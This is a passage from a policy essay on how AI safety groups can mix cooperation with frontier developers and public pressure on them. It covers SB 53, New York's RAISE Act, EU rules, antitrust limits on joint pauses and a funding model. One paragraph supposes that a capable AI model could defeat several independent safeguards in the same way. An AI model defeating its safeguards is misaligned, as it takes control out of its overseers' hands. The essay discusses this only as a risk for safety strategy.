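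On November 30, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Amodei announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company can evidently hold back without having promised to. But stopping general release is a smaller step than the old policy described, which also covered training. Outsiders also can't rely on a decision like this as easily as on a rule they can read beforehand.

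### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt to regulate frontier developers, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, went well beyond their voluntary policies. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom agreed that the problem was urgent but wanted evidence-based rules that could change with the technology. He appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed many of those recommendations. The table is based on an analysis by the California Senate Rules Committee (2025) and on lawyers' summaries of the final law.

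| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Adopt one before training | Publish one and follow it |
| Outside checks | Audits required | Disclose how far outsiders took part in assessments |
| Very dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Means of shutting a model down | Required | Not required |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |

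SB 53's main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, so the law covers dangers that arise before a release. It also bars retaliation against employees who report such risks.

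The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company of this size. Suppose a developer would lose $100 million if it followed its framework and delayed a model by a month. Even if it were certain to be caught, a single maximum fine would offset only 1% of what it gained by ignoring the framework. Bad publicity or an investor lawsuit would probably worry it more.

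The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. In California, this usually means that they proposed it or helped to write it. OpenAI asked about this bill when it subpoenaed Encode's lawyer. The official list has 48 supporters, including labor unions, the California Democratic Party, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project. Anthropic also endorsed the bill shortly before the final votes. The eight listed opponents were all business associations, among them the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which represents technology companies.

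The Senate passed an early version 37 to 0, and the Assembly passed the final version 45 to 7. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act began as a tougher bill but ended up close to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The original bill allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings, reported that Hochul's announcement reduced these to $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' requirements for frameworks and model reports as identical.

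Signing the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is binding. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it. Signatories must have a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

| | California | New York | European Union |
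|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who sees the framework | The public | The public | The AI Office |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

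For a developer with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum European fine would be $300 million. It is the only fine that comes close to the cost of delaying an important product.

The laws in California and Europe also cover revisions. California requires a developer to publish an important change within 30 days and justify it, and the European code calls for an account of how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a vague summary could satisfy either rule, and proposes making companies list every weakened or strengthened commitment. Readers could not identify 60% of the changes in revisions finished before California's law took effect, and 67% of the changes in those finished afterward. There were only three revisions before that date and five after it, too few to conclude that the law had no effect.

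Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, so the threat of fines may already have led to vaguer promises. The timing may also be a coincidence, since Anthropic gave other reasons and now publishes a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. Having a separate framework could also let the company keep its more ambitious goals in documents that prosecutors can't enforce.

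### Attempts to override the states

Congress could replace state laws with federal ones. Newsom had presented SB 53 as a model for other states while the country lacked a full federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that sought to take AI regulation away from the states. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later.

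In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

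Senate negotiators were considering a stronger exchange by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Reuters report that their bill would override state AI laws but require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. That power could be worth more than both state laws together. A federal law that required only disclosure would add little to what California already requires, and could stop states from going further.

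In October, a bill that Anthropic had drafted for congressional offices leaked. Safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and one description called them "viscerally angry." Within days, the company said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the draft bill did not include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company's opening proposal matters because others will bargain down from it. He doubted that the bill was better than no bill, given how much state law it would have overridden.

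Exposure worked quickly here, as it had with OpenAI's agreements for departing employees. But Anthropic promised only a revision. At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was still setting out principles for a federal law.

### What cooperation and pressure each contributed

Voluntary frameworks gave legislators much of the text for these laws. Anthropic says ideas in its policy helped inform the laws in California, New York and Europe. It has an interest in saying so, but SB 53's sponsors made a similar case in a letter supporting an earlier version of the bill. They told legislators that its requirements were minimal compared with what large companies were already doing voluntarily. A company cannot easily call a rule unworkable when it has been following a similar one for two years.

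The same argument helps explain why SB 53 is modest. If the case for a law is that companies already do what it requires, the law can't require much more. Developers had promised in Seoul not to release a model whose risks they could not control, but California did not turn that promise into a general ban. The state enforces such a promise only if the developer has put it in its framework.

Pressure made the promises binding, since developers could not fine themselves and the trade associations opposed SB 53 to the end. Much of that pressure probably came from SB 1047, which had shown that the legislature would pass a far stricter bill. SB 53, a transparency bill, looked moderate by comparison, and the governor had reason to sign it after just vetoing SB 1047. This resembles a radical flank effect, except that the radical element was a bill rather than a group. The veto also led to the expert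 report that SB 53's supporters later cited.

SB 53 may instead have passed simply because it required less, and it might have passed even without SB 1047 before it. One state's history isn't enough to tell. Either way, its supporters included both the Midas Project, which is known for exposing developers, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that has done safety research with Anthropic. They had the backing of unions and a major party, the kind of broad support that the US Climate Action Partnership lacked. Most of their work was ordinary lobbying, and street protest seems to have mattered little. Private advice to officials is harder to assess because it rarely leaves a public record.

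### The Paris Call

Voluntary pledges have continued alongside the laws. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

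The Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. It is weaker in one respect than the Seoul pledge, which gave signatories a date to meet, so anyone could see which companies had missed it. The words "where appropriate" let a company decide that outside testing was not appropriate, and a watchdog would struggle to prove otherwise.

The shared alerts could still be useful. After the summer's break-ins, a warning from one developer might help others find the same fault in their own systems. But two of the largest developers have not joined, and the pledge sets no penalty for a signatory that keeps an incident to itself.

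### How much freedom the regulators have

In the hydropower study, protests and formal objections together delayed projects only where officials had wide discretion. By that standard, California seems a poor place to combine them. Its law requires developers to follow plans they write themselves, and the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law's definitions. Responsibility is also spread across several offices, which made the combination less promising in that study. However, the attorney general can decide whether to sue and is elected, so public anger about an ignored violation could affect that decision.

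New York has given its regulators more freedom. The new office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which has "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority" under the amended law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Groups with technical expertise will be able to comment on its rules, and officials will find it harder to say that the legislature left them no choice. The European AI Office also has wide discretion, because it has to judge whether a framework is good enough and whether a failure deserves a fine. Voters have less influence over it than over an elected attorney general, and it may worry about how the American government would react to a large fine on an American company.

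Even where regulators have wide discretion, AI differs from dams in who benefits when they put off a decision. A power company had to wait for its license, so a nervous regulator's delay helped the project's opponents. Delay helps an AI developer in California, New York or Europe, because it can release a model without waiting for permission. The blocking power that senators discussed would not reverse this unless developers also had to wait for approval before each release.

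## Which mix suits frontier AI developers

The best mix for frontier AI developers is probably one in which some groups evaluate the companies and separate groups pressure them, with much of the pressure aimed at winning laws. The environmental record supports this separation. The case for law depends more on how AI differs from lumber or fast food, because an AI developer that holds back alone falls behind its rivals, and developers that hold back together may break antitrust law.

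### Which environmental findings carry over

Home Depot could stop selling old-growth wood and still sell other wood. An AI developer can likewise publish a test report or give an outside evaluator access and keep selling its models. But a developer that stops training gives up its next product, which is more like Home Depot giving up lumber altogether. The research on campaigns is therefore a better guide to demands for testing, security and disclosure than to demands for a halt.

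Campaigners also have fewer ways to hurt a developer's sales. Protesters could reach Home Depot's customers in hundreds of stores, whereas QuitGPT won over only a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, many of whom switched to another frontier developer. Officials, investors and a developer's own researchers can do it much more harm. So it is especially relevant that environmental activists' testimony to Congress was found to change oil companies' practices, while protests mostly changed the companies' public image.

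Outsiders will find it harder to check whether an AI developer has kept its promises than whether companies kept their environmental ones. Anyone could see whether McDonald's was still using foam, and soy traders could check whether a field had been cleared after a fixed date. Outsiders can see whether a developer has published a safety report, but not whether it has paused a training run or what its models are doing inside the company. If a campaign wins a promise about these hidden activities, someone with access has to check it. Pressure and cooperation are therefore more likely to complement each other in getting AI policies kept than in getting them announced.

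EDF's staff found waste that McDonald's had overlooked. Outside evaluators of AI models have a harder job, because a developer's own safety staff usually know its models better and have more computing power and unpublished data. Some safety researchers outside the companies think outsiders can give little technical help to a developer that already takes safety seriously. They see more value in checking its beliefs, because colleagues who share assumptions can sincerely conclude from weak evidence that a model is safe. METR's reviews fit this view, since METR repeatedly accepted Anthropic's conclusion about risk but found its evidence inadequate.

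The biggest difference is how rivals respond when one company gives in. After Home Depot made its pledge, Lowe's and other competitors made similar commitments, which left fewer rivals to sell the wood it had given up. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a pause by a single AI developer would accomplish little, and cites Anthropic's view that it would only change which company was ahead. A pause could even let the least careful developers catch up. Better testing or disclosure sets a developer back much less, so one developer can adopt it without losing its lead.

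### Staff, speed and a small number of companies

Safety groups have unusually well-placed sympathizers. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers had signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier," asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta's chief scientist. Another signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, went further than the statement and compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

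These employees can argue for a practice from inside, and a company that ignores them may lose them to a competitor. But they are also the people a campaign can most easily offend. A protest that treats everyone at a developer as an enemy may reduce the influence of staff who already agree with the protesters.

AI also changes much faster than forestry. Home Depot gave itself about 40 months to carry out its pledge. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. If that continued for 40 months, the length would increase about a thousandfold. A safeguard designed for today's models could be outdated before a company finished adopting it. Groups should therefore prefer standing arrangements, such as continuous access for evaluators, to promises about a particular model.

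A handful of companies build most frontier models, so a small watchdog can follow all of them. Having so few companies also makes joint action among them easier to arrange, which is one reason antitrust officials would notice it.

### Antitrust limits on slowing down together

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason," weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds, including price fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, so the companies' reasons for making them don't matter. Felstead points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to limit output.

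Safety might not be a defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought their products. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

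The risk depends on how developers arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model if it fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and notifies the other developers. Those developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The table follows Felstead's analysis of three versions of the scheme.

| Version of the scheme | Antitrust risk | Hold on other developers |
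|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Weak |
| Each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor | Intermediate | Stronger |
| All sign a pausing agreement | High | Strongest |

Firm commitments, verification and penalties would make a pause more likely to hold. A plaintiff would also use them to prove that the companies had an agreement.

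The lawsuit over the September slowdown statements concerns a much looser arrangement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers based their complaint almost entirely on executives' public statements. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies understood the legal risk. According to the Associated Press, the plaintiffs don't object to a developer slowing down on its own or asking Congress for regulation.

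Fear of such suits may also discourage much smaller steps. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason the companies don't collaborate more on security. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that antitrust may have been why they left out unreleased models. A company that doesn't want to share its secrets could also use antitrust as an excuse. Developers do share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, though Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details of how it works.

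AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Critics of corporate power are also suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

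Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies. One recalled that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. The Justice Department can already review a proposed collaboration and tell the companies how it sees the law. The department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on such collaborations in December 2024 and were taking comments on possible new ones until April 24, 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026). However, guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

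A law requiring every developer to stop at a set danger threshold would largely remove the problem, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the one least likely to happen soon.

Until then, outside groups can play a role that antitrust law makes it hard for the companies to fill themselves. A group can ask each developer separately to adopt the same practice, as campaigners did with Home Depot's ten largest rivals, and each developer can decide on its own. But the group should not carry assurances from one developer to another, since that could help a plaintiff show that the developers had an agreement.

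### The strategy debate among safety groups

Safety groups disagree about how close to get to the people they want to influence. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, favors quiet work inside institutions, although it mainly targets officials rather than developers. Its co-founder says 70% of its work is invisible and consists of private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker.

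The co-founder argues that officials will later listen to an adviser about catastrophic risk if the adviser first helps them with their own problems. A group that arrives with a list of urgent demands may not get a second meeting. That matters in a country like France, where three or four people in the executive branch may decide AI policy. CeSIA says this approach helped it add questions about whistleblower protection and severe risks to an international reporting framework for AI developers. It also thinks that campaigners who want a moratorium sometimes neglect less demanding requests that could pass, such as mandatory incident reporting.

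Quiet advice has weaknesses that its supporters partly concede. Advisers can lose access after an election, and those who want to keep it may avoid unwelcome subjects. Outsiders can't correct bad advice they never see. It is also hard to know who deserves credit for a policy. CeSIA's co-founder accepts that outside pressure may have helped insiders gain some of their access, and wants both kinds of work to continue.

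Some organizers think the movement has been far too friendly with developers. In their view, years of good relations helped the companies scale up and commercialize their models, while safety groups put almost no real pressure on them. They point to animal welfare groups, which draft binding commitments for companies and raise public pressure during private talks. They also say a group afraid of losing access has already accepted that the company holds the power.

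Others want more pressure without a complete break. They accept protests and lobbying for a moratorium but oppose nuisance lawsuits, which they expect would alienate sympathetic employees and barely slow the companies down. People on both sides agree that relying on private influence alone did not work.

The evidence suggests that cautious groups overestimate how easily they would lose access. METR called Anthropic's case on misalignment far from adequate and still gained wider access that month. The exposure of OpenAI's agreements with departing employees is very unlikely to have offended its staff, since they benefited from the resulting change. But neither case involved a lawsuit to shut a company down, and employees might well react differently to one.

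Part of the disagreement is about whether AI safeguards would fail independently, which environmental history can't settle. Suppose a developer has three safeguards and each fails to stop a dangerous action 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If a capable model can defeat all three in the same way, they fail together up to 20% of the time. People who expect mostly independent failures have good reason to work patiently for one more safeguard, while those who expect one method to defeat every safeguard will see little value in another and may prefer to campaign for a halt to development, even with a small chance of success.

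### Comparing five mixes

The table gives a rough judgment of five ways to divide the movement's effort, based on the environmental studies and the short record with AI developers.

| Mix | Practices gained | Durability | Reach to unwilling developers | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperation | Better tests, technical fixes | Low if access is voluntary | Poor | Weak | High, for skilled staff |
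| Mostly pressure | Disclosure, specific promises | Low without monitoring | Fair | Strong | Low, unless groups are sued |
| Separate specialist groups | Both of the above | Moderate | Fair | Strong if funding is separate | High in total |
| Single groups that do both | Both, but with less access | Moderate | Fair | Mixed | Moderate |
| Mostly law | Minimum standards for all | High, unless overridden | Good within the country | Strong | High and slow |

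A mostly cooperative approach works best with developers that already want to improve. Preparing records for METR led Anthropic to find a break-in it had missed, but a developer that doesn't want to find such problems can decline to invite an evaluator or choose a lenient one. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program is a warning, since its members did not cut toxic pollution more than comparable companies did.

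Organizations that relied mostly on pressure would reach more developers. Pressure has won clear results where an official could block a company's plans, as in OpenAI's restructuring. But campaigners often cannot tell whether a developer is following a technical policy, and a company can respond to a vague demand without committing to anything specific.

A single group that did both could campaign until a developer made a good offer and then help carry it out. But a developer has little reason to share confidential information with a group that may campaign against it next year. Odziemkowska and McDonnell also found that partners known for confrontation gave companies more protection from other critics. A campaigner that became an adviser could therefore weaken the movement's pressure on that developer more than an ordinary evaluator would. Groups that publish grades or test results are a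 partial exception, because the same work lets them praise one developer and criticize another.

Separate specialists avoid most of these problems, but they have to want some of the same things. American companies did less about social and environmental issues when shareholders' demands were more scattered. Evaluators and protesters could agree on a short list of requests, such as letting outside testers publish their findings, even if the protesters also wanted a pause.

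Of the five, only law can compel a developer to act when it refuses both advice and public demands. Law could also make cooperation more independent. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's proposed principles for legislation, which include embedded evaluators with employee-like access and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If the law guaranteed that access, Anthropic could no longer end METR's work at will. Amodei had already called for mandatory testing in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

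But safety groups shouldn't leave the drafting to a developer. Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could create a race to the bottom. Karpf (2026) agreed about the race in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, but noted that Anthropic was winning it and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A slowdown designed by the leading company could help it stay in the lead, whatever its motives.

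The main weakness of a strategy based on law is that it may produce nothing. President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation, and Congress could override existing state laws. If federal legislation failed, groups that had worked only on that would have achieved little, and developers would still decide most safety practices themselves.

The strongest combination is separate groups of evaluators and campaigners who share a legislative goal. Evaluators can show officials which safeguards are practical and where the companies' evidence is weak. Campaigners can give those officials a reason to act despite industry opposition. California's SB 53 had support both from groups that work with developers and from groups that expose them, but it is a modest law in one state.

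### Dividing a fixed budget

How a funder should divide its money between cooperation and pressure depends on how much a partnership dampens pressure from other groups. All the values in this example are assumptions. A funder has $25 million and wants developers to adopt a certain safety practice and keep to it. Let c be the amount it spends on cooperation and p the amount it spends on pressure, both in millions of dollars. The number of percentage points this adds to the chance of success is

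3√c + 4(1 − d)√p,

where d is the share of pressure's effect that the partnership removes. If the funder spends nothing on cooperation, there is no partnership and d is zero. The square roots mean that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, so a group needs four times the money to double its effect. The 3 and the 4 make pressure somewhat more productive than cooperation.

| Dampening (d) | Best split if funding both | Gain from that split | Gain from pressure alone | Better choice |
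|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9m cooperation, $16m pressure | 25.0 points | 20 points | Both |
| One quarter | $12.5m each | 21.2 points | 20 points | Both |
| Three quarters | $22.5m cooperation, $2.5m pressure | 15.8 points | 20 points | Pressure alone |

When the partnership removes a quarter of pressure's effect, the funder should move some money into cooperation, because pressure now achieves less. Once d, the share removed, reaches about 34%, the funder does better to drop the partnership and get the full effect of pressure back.

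If cooperation were the more productive approach, heavy dampening would push the funder toward cooperation instead. With the 3 and the 4 swapped and d at three quarters, the funder does best by spending about $24.2 million on cooperation, which gains 20.3 points. In both cases, heavy dampening is a reason to concentrate on whichever approach works better, while light dampening leaves room for both.

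The funder may not be able to remove the shield, however. Another organization may already be working with the developer and may continue whatever the funder does. If that partnership does little except remove three quarters of the pressure, spending the whole $25 million on pressure gains only 5 points, and the funder should put $22.5 million into better cooperation after all. Before refusing to support a partnership because it might protect a company, a funder should ask whether the company would find another partner.

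Nobody has measured d for AI developers. METR's wider access to Anthropic became public on October 15, 2026, and within six weeks the company faced a lawsuit to freeze its models, a protest at its stock market listing and a hunger strike. The partnership evidently didn't satisfy these critics, which suggests d is small among protesters. It could be larger among legislators or investors, who may assume that a company with evaluators in its offices needs less supervision.

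A partner can also make pressure stronger. If an evaluator's published findings gave campaigners better arguments and made pressure a quarter more effective, d would be minus one quarter. The best split would then be about $6.6 million for cooperation and $18.4 million for pressure, with a gain of 29.2 points, compared with 15.8 points when the partnership heavily dampens pressure. This difference comes entirely from the partnership's effect on outside pressure, so the terms of a partnership can matter more than its budget.

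### Terms for money, publication and exit

Funders who want both approaches should pay for them through separate grants. In the bidding model, a cooperative group could benefit from paying part of a campaigner's costs, but a developer would probably stop trusting an evaluator that paid for protests outside the developer's office. An independent funder can support both without that problem, as long as it doesn't ask campaigners to spare the companies that the evaluators it funds work with.

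Evaluators should also take no fees from developers, buy their own tokens where they can, and keep enough money in reserve to pay their staff if a company withdraws access. Some of their funding should come from donors with no investment in AI companies. Campaigners can be hurt by legal disputes, as the Midas Project was when a dispute with OpenAI made insurance hard to buy. Funders could set up a shared legal defense fund for small groups, which would make it harder for a developer to silence them with subpoenas.

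An evaluator should settle its publication rights before it gets access. The developer needs to be able to remove trade secrets and details that would help attackers, but not to veto the conclusions. The evaluator should be free to say when evidence has been removed and whether that evidence made it more or less worried. It should also bar the developer from using its name in marketing, as EDF did with McDonald's. Campaigners can help by publicly demanding these rights, since none of the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference.

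An evaluator that never leaves a partnership can end up protecting a developer it no longer believes, so it should also say in advance what would make it leave, such as the developer suppressing a finding or refusing access to an important model in internal use. If either side ends the arrangement, both should be free to explain why.

Campaigners also need a way to end a campaign, because a developer has little reason to accept a demand if it expects the same protests afterward. A group that wants a full halt to AI development can promise to end its campaign over testing once an evaluator confirms that the company has kept its agreement, though it can't honestly promise to leave the company alone altogether. It can also say that it will resume the testing campaign if the company breaks the agreement.
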